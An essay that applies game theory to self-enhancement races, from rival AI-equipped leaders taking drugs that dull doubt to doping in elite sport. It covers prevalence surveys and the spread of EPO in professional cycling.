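# Competitive pressure toward emotional and cognitive self-enhancement among rivals

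## What self-enhancement among rivals means and why powerful AI raises the question

Self-enhancement is the use of a drug, hormone or device to change one's own abilities, feelings or motives in order to perform better rather than to treat an illness. Cyclists have done it with hormones, students with stimulants, and musicians with heart medicines that stop their hands from shaking. Some would have been happy to go without, but they believed their rivals had taken the drug and did not want to lose to them by abstaining.

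The same process might reach people with far more power. Suppose that two companies own equally capable AI systems, and that the head of one begins to decide faster, without visible worry, and to win. Rumours spread that a pill is responsible. Would the head of the other company take a drug that dulls doubt? Would a minister or a general take one if a rival government had an equally powerful AI and its leaders seemed to have done so? The question is hypothetical, and most of the relevant evidence comes from outside AI, from athletes and office workers who suspected one another of taking drugs and from research on what the drugs do.

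### The main terms

Whether a drug is a treatment or an enhancement depends on who takes it. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) is a treatment for someone with attention deficit disorder, but an enhancement for a healthy trader who takes it to work late. Strictly speaking, coffee is also an enhancement.

Restraint here means the hesitation, empathy and risk aversion that hold a person back from a harmful or dangerous act. Risk aversion is a preference for a safer option over a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average return. Someone who takes a certain £500 over a coin toss for £1,050 or nothing gives up £25 on average to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Restraint slows people down at moments when delay may save lives. It can also be poor judgement, as when a commander hesitates too long or someone pities the wrong person, and a person in a contest may come to see it as a handicap.

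A principal is a person whose instructions or values an AI system serves, such as a company head, an official or a commander.

A positional advantage is a benefit that comes only from being ahead of others, so it disappears when everyone has the same means. If an exam admits the top hundred candidates, a pill worth ten extra marks is valuable to the first person who takes it. Once every candidate takes it, the same hundred get in, but they have paid for the pill and may have slept worse. By contrast, when a surgeon stays alert through a night shift, the patient benefits however alert other surgeons are. Many real enhancements bring both kinds of benefit. A stimulant, for example, may help a researcher beat a rival to a result and also produce a result worth having.

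An enhancement race is a process in which each rival's use of an enhancement gives the others a reason to use it too. It need not involve everyone, because some people who have a reason to take a drug still refuse.

### Sharper thinking and weaker feeling

Cognitive enhancement aims to improve wakefulness, attention or memory, while emotional enhancement aims to change feelings and motives, such as by reducing fear, doubt or pity. The two raise different worries. A general who can stay awake for thirty hours may otherwise be the same person, but one who has stopped minding casualties has changed in the way that matters most to the people being bombed.

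Some drugs have both emotional and cognitive effects. Amphetamine raises the levels of noradrenaline and dopamine, two chemicals that nerve cells use to signal to one another. Noradrenaline helps keep the brain awake and attentive. Dopamine also plays a part in attention, as well as in wanting things, feeling rewarded and being ready to make an effort. So someone who takes a tablet to stay awake can also end up elated and sure of success. Beta-blockers, which are heart medicines, block the action of adrenaline on the body, so a violinist who takes one to reduce fear also gets a steadier bow arm.

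A drug's emotional effects depend on the dose and the person, and the same amphetamine can make one user bold and another anxious. Users are also poor judges of these effects, since they have to assess their own confidence with the brain that the drug has altered. An official who would never agree to take a pill to reduce pity might well take one to stay awake. People can therefore enter an enhancement race for the cognitive effects and get emotional effects they didn't ask for.

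### Five conditions for spread

Plenty of people compete without drugging themselves. Five conditions favour an enhancement race:

1. Rivals have a usable means, which is to say a drug, hormone or device that they can obtain and tolerate.
2. It gives an advantage, or they believe that it does.
3. The prize depends on rank, so that one competitor's gain is another's loss.
4. Competitors suspect that their rivals already use it.
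5. Detection is weak, or the penalties are too light to deter.

All five are matters of degree, and a strong one can make up for a weak one. Belief in a drug can make up for its lack of effect, so a worthless pill will spread among people who are convinced that it wins medals. Weak detection increases suspicion, because people can't prove they are clean if nobody tests them. When all five are present, refusing the drug can leave a person worse off than taking it, even when every rival would rather that nobody took it.

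### Why a principal's character matters more when AI carries out the orders

Even the most ruthless rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, counts officials and soldiers who refuse or delay unlawful orders among the real checks on government. Its example is South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, when various commanders refused orders and, in Forethought's judgement, probably prevented something worse. An AI system that answers to one person, or that has no limits on what it will do, would not refuse. It would also remove another restraint on leaders, the slowness of getting thousands of people in a large bureaucracy to do anything.

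Suppose an unlawful order must pass through ten officers, each with an independent one in ten chance of refusing. The order gets through about 35 times in 100 (0.9 to the tenth power). If software that always obeys replaces eight of the officers, the order gets through 81 times in 100. If software replaces all ten, only the person giving the order can still balk. Real refusals are not independent, since one officer's example can embolden or frighten the next, but an order is still more likely to get through when fewer officers can refuse it. A drug that dulls a commander's doubt removes one check among many when sober colonels must pass on the order, but it removes the last human check when the chain is fully automated.

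This is also why making AI systems obey faithfully does not solve the problem. Forethought points out that a perfectly loyal AI is catastrophic if whoever it obeys is staging a coup. Anthropic's model Claude has reportedly already been used in military operations, playing a part in the American raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and helping with targeting against Iran. Companies face a weaker version of the problem. They too have needed many employees, which limits what any one person at the top can do, but they are smaller than the state and lack its monopoly on legitimate violence.

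The loss of these checks is not inevitable, though. Developers could train government systems to follow the law as well as instructions, and AI agents leave written records that are far easier to audit than a colonel's memory. If lawmakers required these features, a principal's state of mind would matter less. Forethought argues that such oversight of surveillance and the use of force does not exist and is not on track to exist.

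### Where the worry comes from

In two short posts from December 2018, listed first in the online index *Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, asked why researchers who distrust machines so readily assume that the people in charge of them are safe. Dai argued that many faults of AI systems have human counterparts. A machine-learning system that behaves well on the kind of data it learned from can behave absurdly on other data. Similarly, people's moral sense developed in a narrow range of situations, and nobody knows how it performs when they suddenly gain enormous power. Dai called such faults "human safety problems". Even an AI that faithfully served its users might cause these problems, by giving people power faster than they could develop morally or by producing arguments that were wrong but irresistible.

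Dai hoped that AI could also support people's existing safety mechanisms, including moral and philosophical reflection. A reader replied that reflection is the dangerous part and that instinct keeps it in check: someone following a grand theory may conclude that a class of people must die to bring in a golden age, but still feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings are no guide in situations far from those that formed them, but later suggested that feeling and reasoning should act as checks on each other. If that is right, emotional enhancement is worse than it looks, because someone who silences pity or dread in order to think clearly loses a check on their reasoning just when it may be going wrong.

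Dai also wrote that rivals with AI systems each have an incentive to use them to manipulate the others' values, and that people with simple goals seem to have the upper hand over people with complicated values and moral doubts. Dai was writing about people whom AI corrupts. The further claim that they might alter themselves to keep up needs a theory of competition to support it.

Analysts of AI had long feared that developers in a close race would cut corners on safety. In 2020 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, extended this concern to any human value that trades off against competitive performance, arguing that intense competition gives people an incentive to sacrifice it. He called this "value erosion" and traced the idea to earlier writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2004. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers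 organisation, Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, said that technology "merely opens the door" and that military and economic competition pushes people through it, because a group that adopts a useful technology puts pressure on every group that has not.

One of Dafoe's readers objected that competition often rewards safety, since parents pay extra for safe baby products and car makers advertise their crash protection. The reader saw a problem only where the harm falls on third parties. Dafoe granted that competition will supply whatever safety helps competitors win, but argued that it erodes any safety beyond that. Dafoe held that this can happen even when the risk falls on the competitor alone, because a person can rationally accept more danger to keep up in a fiercer contest. Self-enhancement can endanger the competitor or other people. A cyclist on a dangerous drug bears most of the risk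 personally, while a general who has lost all pity passes nearly all of it to others, and so has less reason to stop.

Dafoe added that the pressure is greatest when rivals are closely matched, and slight when one is so far ahead that effort makes no difference. In a model of the race to human-level AI that the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita discussed in a University of Chicago account, each firm also puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter.

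### The rivalry in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, those that build the most capable models, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Each company and each country, they wrote, is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He proposed outside evaluators within each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.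 In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation that would include speed limits, but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. These statements concern the pace of companies and countries, and don't establish whether the people who run them are under similar pressure to enhance their own emotions and thinking. But when competitors say they dare not slow down alone, they are in a contest where the prize depends on rank.

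Rivals can copy caution too. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is unpersuaded, and argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that stays at the front to set a good example also induces the others to move faster. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom and notes that Anthropic was winning it while preparing to sell shares to the public.

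The political response has so far consisted of promises. On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By the end of the month, six companies had signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. China called the labs' appeal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

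## How rivalry makes an optional enhancement hard to refuse

Competitors who say they dare not slow down alone are describing what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the other does, but when both choose selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. According to *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen, 2023), Breivik was the first to analyse doping this way, in 1987.

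### Two equal rivals

Suppose two equally able rivals compete for a prize worth 100. Using an enhancement takes 10 off the user's result, to account for its price, side effects and any guilt. It raises the user's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 if the other abstains, but if both use it, each has a 0.5 chance again. The table shows the first rival's average result after any deduction.

| | Second rival abstains | Second rival uses |
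|---|---|---|
| First rival abstains | 50 | 20 |
| First rival uses | 70 | 40 |

Each rival gains 20 by using the drug, whatever the other does, so both use it and end up with 40 each instead of 50. A rival who stops alone drops from 40 to 20. An agreement to abstain helps little unless each can check on the other, because a rival who secretly breaks it gets 70.

The general rule depends on the value of the prize (V), the cost of the drug (c) and a lone user's chance of winning (p). Against a rival who abstains, using the drug changes a competitor's average result from V/2 to pV − c. Against a rival who uses it, the change is from (1 − p)V to V/2 − c. The gain is (p − ½)V − c in both cases, so a competitor does better by using the drug whenever c is below (p − ½)V, which is 30 in the example. In Haugen's version, the drug guarantees victory over a rival who abstains, so p is 1 and the threshold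 is half the prize.

For equal rivals, then, the dilemma exists only if the drug costs something but less than 30. Above 30 neither rival takes it, and if it is free both take it and neither is worse off. The drug does the most damage when its cost is just under 30. At a cost of 29, both rivals would still take it and each would end up with 21, so together they would have lost more than half the prize.

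Haugen doubts that such games are common in ordinary business. A prize of more than twice the cost means a return of over 100%, which is rare in a competitive market because prices are close to costs. Such returns are normal for top athletes, and Haugen also expects them in music, literature, film and visual art. By the same reasoning, a clerk has little reason to take a risky drug for a small bonus, but someone fighting for control of a whole market may have a strong reason to take one.

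### What penalties can do

A penalty deters use of the drug when the expected penalty, its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it, exceeds what using the drug is worth, which is 20 in the example. The penalty must therefore be more than 40 if testers catch half of all users, and more than 400, or four times the prize, if they catch one in twenty.

Scientific American's *The Doping Game* (2008) works through a similar case for professional cycling, with illustrative figures. Winning the Tour de France is worth $10 million, an ordinary year's racing $1 million, and testers catch 10% of dopers, who lose $1 million. Doping against a clean rival then has an expected value of $8.9 million, compared with $1 million for riding clean. After reforms that raise the detection rate to 90% and the penalty to $5 million, the same choice has an expected loss of $3.5 million.

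Most of that change comes from better detection. If the organisers had raised only the penalty, doping would still have been worth $8.5 million. If they had raised only the chance of catching dopers, it would have been worth $0.1 million, and riding clean would have been the better choice.

Bans also do little to deter an athlete who is about to retire, and tests may not detect a drug until years after the race. In a doctoral thesis, Wu (2019) proposed that athletes pay part of their earnings into a fund and draw on it only well after their careers, if they have not been caught doping. In a laboratory contest, this scheme compared favourably with traditional policies such as bans and fines.

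### Unequal rivals

*The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) showed that doping is a prisoner's dilemma only between rivals with equal prospects. Suppose the prize is still 100 and the cost still 10, but a favourite beats an underdog 80 times in 100 when both are clean. Taking the drug alone would help the underdog more, raising the underdog's chance of winning from 20 in 100 to 40, compared with a rise from 80 to 84 for the favourite.

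No pair of choices is now stable. If both are clean, the underdog gains by doping. The favourite then gains by doping too, which returns the underdog to 20 wins in 100 with the cost of the drug on top, so the underdog stops. Against a clean rival, doping gives the favourite only four extra wins in 100, less than the drug's cost of 10, so the favourite stops too. The underdog then has a reason to start again.

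In the only equilibrium, each competitor chooses at random whether to dope. By Berentsen's formulas, the favourite dopes 62.5% of the time and the underdog 37.5%, yet the favourite wins slightly less often than in a clean contest. The favourite's average payoff falls from 80 to 72.5, and the underdog's from 20 to 17.5. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because neither has a choice that is best whatever the other does, but both are still worse off than if the drug did not exist.

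Inequality between rivals also complicates penalties. Under the Olympic rules that Berentsen examined, everyone who tested positive faced disqualification and the same fine, wherever they had finished. An underdog with a 5% chance of winning 100 can expect to win 5 on average. If 2% of clean athletes wrongly test positive, a fine of 300 costs this underdog 6 on average, so it is better not to compete. A fine low enough to keep underdogs in the contest may be too low to stop them doping. Disqualification can even tempt a hopeless underdog to dope, since the favourite might be disqualified.

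Berentsen proposes punishing winners heavily and losers lightly or not at all. If only a winner pays the fine of 300, it costs the clean underdog 0.3 on average but still penalises dopers when they win. Organisers also need fewer tests to keep the contest clean. O'Sullivan, in *Asymmetric Doping Effects and Sanctions in Sporting Contests*, found that sanctions proportional to prizes can always deter doping, even when the drug helps the weaker athlete more.

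### Larger fields

Most contests have more than two entrants. Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013), in *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, modeled a contest among any number of equally good athletes, in which anyone who takes the drug always beats those who don't. In their model, the outcome depends on how much the prize drops from each rank to the next.

If the prizes fall in equal steps, such as 100, 50 and 0, either everyone dopes or nobody does. The gain from doping is always half the gap between the first and last prize, however many athletes already dope, so if doping is worthwhile for one athlete, it is worthwhile for all of them.

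If the winner takes everything, the gain from doping shrinks as more athletes dope. With three athletes and a single prize of 100, the first doper gains 67, the second 50 and the third 33. At an expected cost of 40, two of them dope and the third does better to stay clean. The dopers end up with 10 each and the abstainer with nothing, whereas each could have expected 33 in a clean contest. The race can therefore leave everyone worse off even when some athletes abstain. With a hundred athletes and an expected cost of 10, only about ten would dope, because an eleventh would have a one in eleven chance of winning 100, which is worth about 9.

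Steep prizes therefore make it hard to predict who will dope, and Haugen and colleagues showed that the range of costs that produces such mixed outcomes widens as the field grows. They suggested that cross-country skiing may have worsened its doping problem by replacing staggered starts with mass starts, in which more skiers could realistically win. They did not recommend equal steps between prizes, because spectators want to see athletes compete hard for first place.

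### When the audience punishes scandal

All these calculations treat the testers' effort as fixed. *Nobody's Innocent* (Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp, 2016) instead models a sport in which the organisers decide whether to test and the customers (spectators, sponsors and broadcasters) withdraw their support after a scandal. In this model, the threat of a boycott encourages doping.

In one model of doping, catching a doper is worth 8 to an organiser if customers stay but only 4 if they leave, while letting a doper go undetected is worth 5. If customers always stay, the organiser has a reason to look for dopers, and athletes dope 25% of the time. If customers leave after scandals, the organiser does better not to look, and because athletes know this, all of them dope. Even if customers are suspicious when there are no scandals, athletes still dope about 59% of the time. The percentages depend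 on invented payoffs, but the organiser's motive for not looking is realistic. German public television stopped its live broadcasts of the Tour de France after one doping case, and several sponsors have left cycling.

Buechel and colleagues found that publishing all tests, including negative ones, is a partial remedy. Customers can then reward a sport for testing, which makes a clean outcome possible. But it also remains possible that everyone dopes, unless customers insist on seeing tests. The model has a single representative athlete, so it leaves out rivalry between athletes, but it explains why detection can stay weak even when organisers would prefer a clean sport.

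### Suspicion and belief

In the first example, suspicion makes no difference, because using the drug is worth 20 whatever the other rival does. Suspicion matters once people dislike being the first to cheat. In *Le dilemme du sportif*, a survey of the theory, Eber (2008) concluded that repeating the contest hardly changes the incentive to dope, but that norms of fair play may change the nature of the game.

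Suppose that guilt lowers a competitor's payoff from using the drug by 25 if the rival is clean, but not if the rival is also using. Against a clean rival, the drug now brings 45 instead of 70, which is less than the 50 from abstaining. Against a user, it still brings 40, compared with 20 from abstaining. Two competitors will therefore both abstain if they trust each other, and otherwise both use the drug. A competitor who thinks there is more than a one in five chance that the other is using does better to use it too. Rumours can therefore start an enhancement race, and so can severe penalties, if people take them as a sign that cheating is common.

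Suspecting that a rival will cheat can also reduce a competitor's incentive to cheat. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) models contestants who choose how hard to try after seeing who has cheated. Two cheats are evenly matched and must try harder, while a lone cheat gets most of the prize with less effort. If cheating doubles the effect of effort, the gain from cheating against a clean rival is about 19% of what the contestant stands to win, compared with 14% against another cheat. The smaller gain may still be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

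A drug can spread even if it doesn't work. If the pill in the first example had no effect, but both rivals believed that it raised a lone user's chance of winning to 0.8, they would make the same calculation as before, both take it, and each end up with 40. They wouldn't learn of their mistake from experience, because each would still win half the time, as they would expect if the pill worked and both were taking it. To find out, one of them would have to stop, and each believes that he would then win 30 fewer contests in every 100.

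Kayser and de Block (2020), in *Would relaxation of the anti-doping rule lead to Red Queen effects?*, note that many substances on the World Anti-Doping Agency's prohibited list lack good evidence that they improve performance. One is meldonium, a heart medicine, for which they found no evidence of benefit in healthy people. The agency doesn't give its reasons for listing a particular substance. Athletes mostly assume that whatever is on the list works, so a ban can make a useless drug attractive to them.

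### Choice, selection and orders

Enhancement can spread through selection as well as individual choice, when abstainers are eliminated from a contest and those who already use the drug remain. In Scientific American's cycling example, a clean rider among dopers has a 50% chance of losing a place on the team.

Selection can quickly increase the share of drug users among the winners. Suppose that a fifth of the entrants in a knockout tournament use a drug that gives them an 80% chance of beating a clean opponent, and that nobody starts or stops. On average, users make up 30% of those left after one round, 42% after two, 57% after three and 71% after four. A company that promotes whoever closes the most deals could fill its senior ranks with users in the same way, even if none of them had thought about what their rivals were taking. Selection favors users only if the drug works, whereas people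 may choose to take a drug because they wrongly believe it does.

Third, a coach or manager can order people to take an enhancement. In 2012, coaches and sports scientists at Essendon, an Australian football club, ran a supplements programme that included substances later found to be illegal. A coach or manager who gives such an order shares in the winnings but not the side effects, and often avoids any penalty. The person taking the drug may not want it or even know they are taking it.

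Wu and Bayer studied this arrangement in a laboratory contest between two teams, each with a contestant and a manager. Both members of a team said whether they wanted to cheat, and chance decided whose wish counted. When fines were high, making the manager pay part of the fine reduced cheating. In theory, sharing a low fine should have increased cheating because the contestant had less to fear. But cheating did not increase, even when the experimenters lowered the fines further. So penalizing only the user leaves part of the problem unaddressed when the pressure comes from a superior.

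### Hard training and the case for a ban

Haugen models two equal athletes choosing whether to train, and the payoffs form the same prisoner's dilemma as for doping. Both athletes train, neither gains on the other, and both end up tired. New running shoes and better physiotherapists create the same dilemma. If this structure were enough reason to condemn doping, we would also have to condemn most of what athletes do.

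Chwang, in *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned*, accepts that doping resembles training but still defends a ban. Each athlete would most like to be the only one allowed to dope. A league can't give everyone that privilege, and each athlete's next best option is a ban on doping for all. Chwang argues that training is different because athletes enjoy some of it, spectators would lose interest in players who never practised, and policing it might take a chaperone for every athlete. Testing for any trace of a drug, by contrast, costs no more than testing for a large dose. Where training does serious harm, sports bodies sometimes limit it, as American college sport does to protect students' education. The same reasoning favours some safety rules. Hockey players went without helmets for a slight advantage over one another until the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979.

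The dilemma also concerns only the people in the contest. Haugen points out that oil producers who can't agree to restrict their output are in a prisoner's dilemma, but everyone who buys petrol benefits from their failure to agree. Whether an enhancement race is bad overall therefore depends on how it affects outsiders, such as surgeons' patients or civilians in a war.

Petersen (2022), in *Are You Game–Theoretically?*, argues that the game-theoretic argument alone does not justify a ban on doping. Some doping is harmless, and it isn't obvious why sport should accept other injuries but not those from drugs. Doping can also have benefits besides beating a rival. Athletes also respond to it differently, so some would gain on others even if everyone doped.

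Chwang concedes the first point and would not ban a drug that is cheap and harmless. The last point is the most damaging, since the dilemma requires both rivals to prefer a clean contest. In the first example, a rival who would win more than 60 times in 100 when both use the drug is better off if both use it than if neither does. Kayser and de Block give evidence that people respond differently to the same training or drug. When researchers put 742 inactive people through the same 20 weeks of endurance training, aerobic capacity rose by 19% on average, but it barely changed in about 5% of them and rose by 40% in another 5%. Responses to erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells, also vary.

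Chwang replies that athletes rarely have good reason to think they are among the lucky ones. For everyone who would win a prize only with doping, someone else would win it only without. These gains and losses cancel out, so the harm to health favours a ban. That seems right for drugs that do real damage. But Kayser and de Block think that people often exaggerate the dangers, and they doubt that game theory can predict how athletes would behave if doping were legal. People depart from calculated self-interest in many ways, and researchers can hardly test the models against dopers' behaviour because dopers hide it.

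Chwang's case also depends on someone being able to enforce the ban. A baseball league can test its players and expel them, so Chwang calls doping in such leagues a trivial problem compared with pollution, where it is unclear who has the authority to act. Two rival companies in one country have a government that could set and enforce such a rule, but two rival governments have no equivalent authority over them.

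## Doping by choice in elite sport

Dopers hide what they do, so nobody knows exactly how common doping is. About 1–2% of drug-test samples come back positive each year, but this is only a minimum, because many drugs leave the body within days and laboratories cannot detect some methods. Dopers also have good reason to lie when asked directly.

### Asking a question that nobody can be caught answering

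In a randomised-response survey, chance determines which question each person answers. For example, 900 athletes might each think of someone whose birthday they know. If the birthday falls between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answers "yes" or "no" to whether that person was born in the first half of the year. If it falls later in the month, the athlete answers whether they have doped in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knows whose birthday it was, so a "yes" does not show that the athlete has doped.

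The researchers can still work out the rate for the group. About 300 athletes will get the harmless question, and about 150 of them will say yes. If 390 athletes say yes in total, the other 240 must be among the 600 who got the doping question, so 40% of those 600 doped.

In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues used this design to survey 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. About 93% of the athletes they approached took part. From the answers, they estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had knowingly doped in the past year. Drug testers at the same events caught 2 of 440 athletes (0.5%) and 24 of 670 (3.6%), respectively.

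Some athletes answered too fast to have read the questions properly. They had to press "yes" twice to reach the survey, and a few may have kept pressing it. When Ulrich and colleagues excluded the fastest 30% or more, the doping estimates fell to 30–31% and 45–49%, so they concluded that at least 30% and 45% had doped. They thought most other kinds of misbehaviour would make these figures too low, since dopers have more reason than others to refuse the survey or lie in it.

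### A dispute over the figures

A second survey at the same two events showed athletes five statements, four about birthdays and one admitting to doping, and asked only how many were true. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reported much lower doping rates from this survey than from the first. The same athletes answered both surveys at the World Championships, so the gap there must come from the methods. At the Pan-Arab Games, both surveys also asked about vitamins, minerals and herbal supplements, which athletes have little reason to hide.

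| Method | Doping, World Championships | Doping, Pan-Arab Games | Supplements, Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% | – |
| Randomised-response survey | 43.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| The same, without the fastest answers | 30–31% | 45–49% | 64–65% |
| Five-statement survey | 21.2% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| The same, allowing for miscounting | 36.7% | 39.9% | 55.3% |

Petróczi and colleagues suggest that 1 January birthdays may have inflated the higher estimates. In some countries many births go unrecorded, and people put that date on forms. Anyone who thinks of a person with that birthday gets the harmless question and answers yes. If this applied to 90 of the 900 athletes in the example above, a true doping rate of 20% would look like 30.5%, and a true rate of zero would look like 12.5%. Petróczi and colleagues also cite a study of British club athletes in which the five-statement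 method put past-year doping at 12.8% and the birthday method put it at 55.4%, which is hard to believe.

The lower estimates are also in doubt, because the five-statement survey found that only 8.6% of athletes took supplements, while other research finds that about 70% of elite athletes do. In a reply, *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) proposed that athletes had lost count of the true statements, because they had to keep the total in their heads while moving to another screen. Allowing for this gives the figures in the last row of the table and fits the answers about as well overall as the original analysis did. They also showed that if 55% of athletes doped and everyone overlooked a quarter of the true statements, the analysis by Petróczi and colleagues would report a doping rate of only 11%. Some later writers have described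 the lower figures as a re-analysis of the 2011 randomised-response data, but they come from the separate five-statement survey.

Blood samples provide a check that doesn't depend on honesty or arithmetic. Petróczi and colleagues cite an estimate, based on blood values, that 18% of the endurance athletes at the 2011 World Championships were blood doping, which means using drugs or transfusions to raise the number of red blood cells. This estimate excludes steroids and every other kind of doping. The doping rate at the World Championships therefore seems likely to be between a fifth and two-fifths, but the estimates for the Pan-Arab Games are too far apart to settle on a figure.

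Broader and more recent studies point to lower rates. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies that used randomised-response surveys and similar methods. It estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year and 22.6% at some point in their lives. Many of these athletes competed well below world level, where the rewards for doping are smaller. In the studies that checked, an average of 29% of participants had not followed the survey instructions, so even the combined estimates are rough.

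For *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (2024), Davoren, Rulison and colleagues surveyed 1,398 elite American athletes in 2020, asking them directly about doping with strong promises of anonymity. Between 6.5% and 9.2% reported using a prohibited substance or method in the past year. The most common was cannabis during competition, at 4.2%, while 1.1% reported using steroids or similar drugs and 0.6% reported manipulating their blood. These figures are probably underestimates. In a German study that Petróczi and colleagues describe, 0.2% of athletes admitted doping when asked directly, compared with 6.8% in a randomised-response survey.

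By nearly all these estimates, most athletes did not dope in a given year, even though many had a reason to. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* notes that such surveys rarely cover particular drugs, so they cannot show how any one drug spread. The best-documented case of a drug spreading is professional cycling in the 1990s, where abstainers became a small minority.

### How EPO spread through cycling

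Cycling's governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), later set up the Cycling Independent Reform Commission to investigate the UCI's past. The commission's *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale* (2015) draws on interviews with riders, doctors and officials, and on earlier police and court investigations.

EPO reached professional cycling in the late 1980s or early 1990s. It increases the number of red blood cells, so more oxygen reaches the muscles, and estimates put the average gain in performance at 10–15%. Nobody the Commission interviewed thought EPO made no difference. The UCI banned it in 1991 but did not start testing for it until 2001. A 1994 report estimated that 60–80% of professional riders in Italy were using it, and some riders told the Commission that more than 90% of the whole field was. All five conditions for spread were present: riders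 could get the drug, it worked, they were racing for places, they could see rivals speeding up, and no test could catch them.

Riders also knew that EPO was dangerous. The drug thickens the blood, and dehydration during a long race thickens it further, which can cause clots, strokes and heart failure. Former riders described getting up at night to pedal a stationary bicycle and keep their blood moving. Journalists and others linked about 20 deaths in the late 1980s to the drug, though without proof.

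In 1997 the UCI began to measure riders' haematocrit, the percentage of the blood made up of red cells, and to bar anyone above 50% from racing for 15 days. A German inquiry later reported that Bjarne Riis had a haematocrit of 60% to 64% when he won the Tour de France in 1996. The rule probably saved lives. But few riders had a natural level above 45%, so most could dope up to the limit, and they bought centrifuges to check that they had not exceeded it. One former rider said that anyone who had not used EPO before the rule certainly started afterwards. According to the Commission's witnesses, the UCI had wanted a limit of 53% and the riders asked for 50%. If so, riders who were unwilling to stop on their own still wanted a tighter limit on everyone, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma.

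### Choice, pressure and leaving

The Commission describes a typical career. A gifted amateur who had kept up with the best of his generation without drugs turned professional and found that his old rivals were now much faster. He soon realised that neither training nor equipment explained the difference, and he had to choose between doping and falling behind.

Some riders then sought out drugs for themselves. Riders from Belgium and the Netherlands drove to Germany to buy them, and others hired a doctor. One rider paid Eufemiano Fuentes, a Spanish doctor, more than €30,000 over two years to plan and administer his doping. Even that was not purely a private decision, because his team arranged and paid for his flights to Madrid.

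In other cases, the team initiated the doping. Some teams introduced it into a young rider's training once he saw that he was not good enough without it, while others told newcomers they would need to take "something". In 1998, police stopped a car belonging to the Festina team and found 234 doses of EPO, 80 of growth hormone and 160 of testosterone. A French court later established that the team had a doping system. After the scandal, several managers stopped supplying drugs and left riders to find outside doctors. Doping was now formally the rider's decision, but these managers still expected it and the pressure on riders was unchanged.

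The few riders who rejected doping and quit the sport had alternatives, such as a university degree, whereas many young professionals came from poorer families and had no comparable job waiting. The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), which exposed the doping on Lance Armstrong's team, also reported that many athletes gave up their dreams rather than endanger their health. Their departure raised the proportion of dopers among those who stayed, even if nobody new started doping.

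We cannot tell from the testimony how many riders took each path. Riders who confess have a reason to say they had no choice, and most of those who left early never gave evidence. Still, the three paths were closely connected, since each clean rider who gave in or went home made the next one's position harder. Governments have also ordered athletes to dope, which is different from a team pressuring an employee who can resign.

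### What the biological passport changed

At first, better tests changed how athletes doped more than whether they doped. When a test for EPO approached in 2000, Armstrong's team switched to transfusions of the riders' own blood, which no test could detect. Others injected small doses of EPO into a vein, where it cleared sooner than when injected under the skin.

In 2008 the UCI introduced the athlete biological passport, a record of a rider's blood values over time. It compares each rider with his own earlier results, whereas the 50% rule applied one limit to everyone. A rider whose natural haematocrit is 43% can no longer raise it to 49% without arousing suspicion. An abnormal pattern can itself be grounds for a ban, and testers also use it to decide whom to test. In the first three years, 26 riders tested positive for EPO or similar drugs, 20 of them after an abnormal profile led to a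 targeted test.

Riders found ways round the passport too. One told the Cycling Independent Reform Commission that his doctor had cut his transfusions to 150–200 ml of blood, whereas teams had once used 500 ml bags. Others took a tiny dose of EPO in the evening, confident that it would be undetectable by six in the morning, when testers could next call. But smaller doses bring smaller benefits, and the Commission reports that the gain from EPO fell from 10–15% to perhaps 3–5%, which is small enough for clean riders to have a chance of winning, especially in shorter stages. The passport can therefore weaken an enhancement race even when it misses most users, because it limits the advantage they can gain. It also gives a young rider some reason to believe that he can have a career without drugs.

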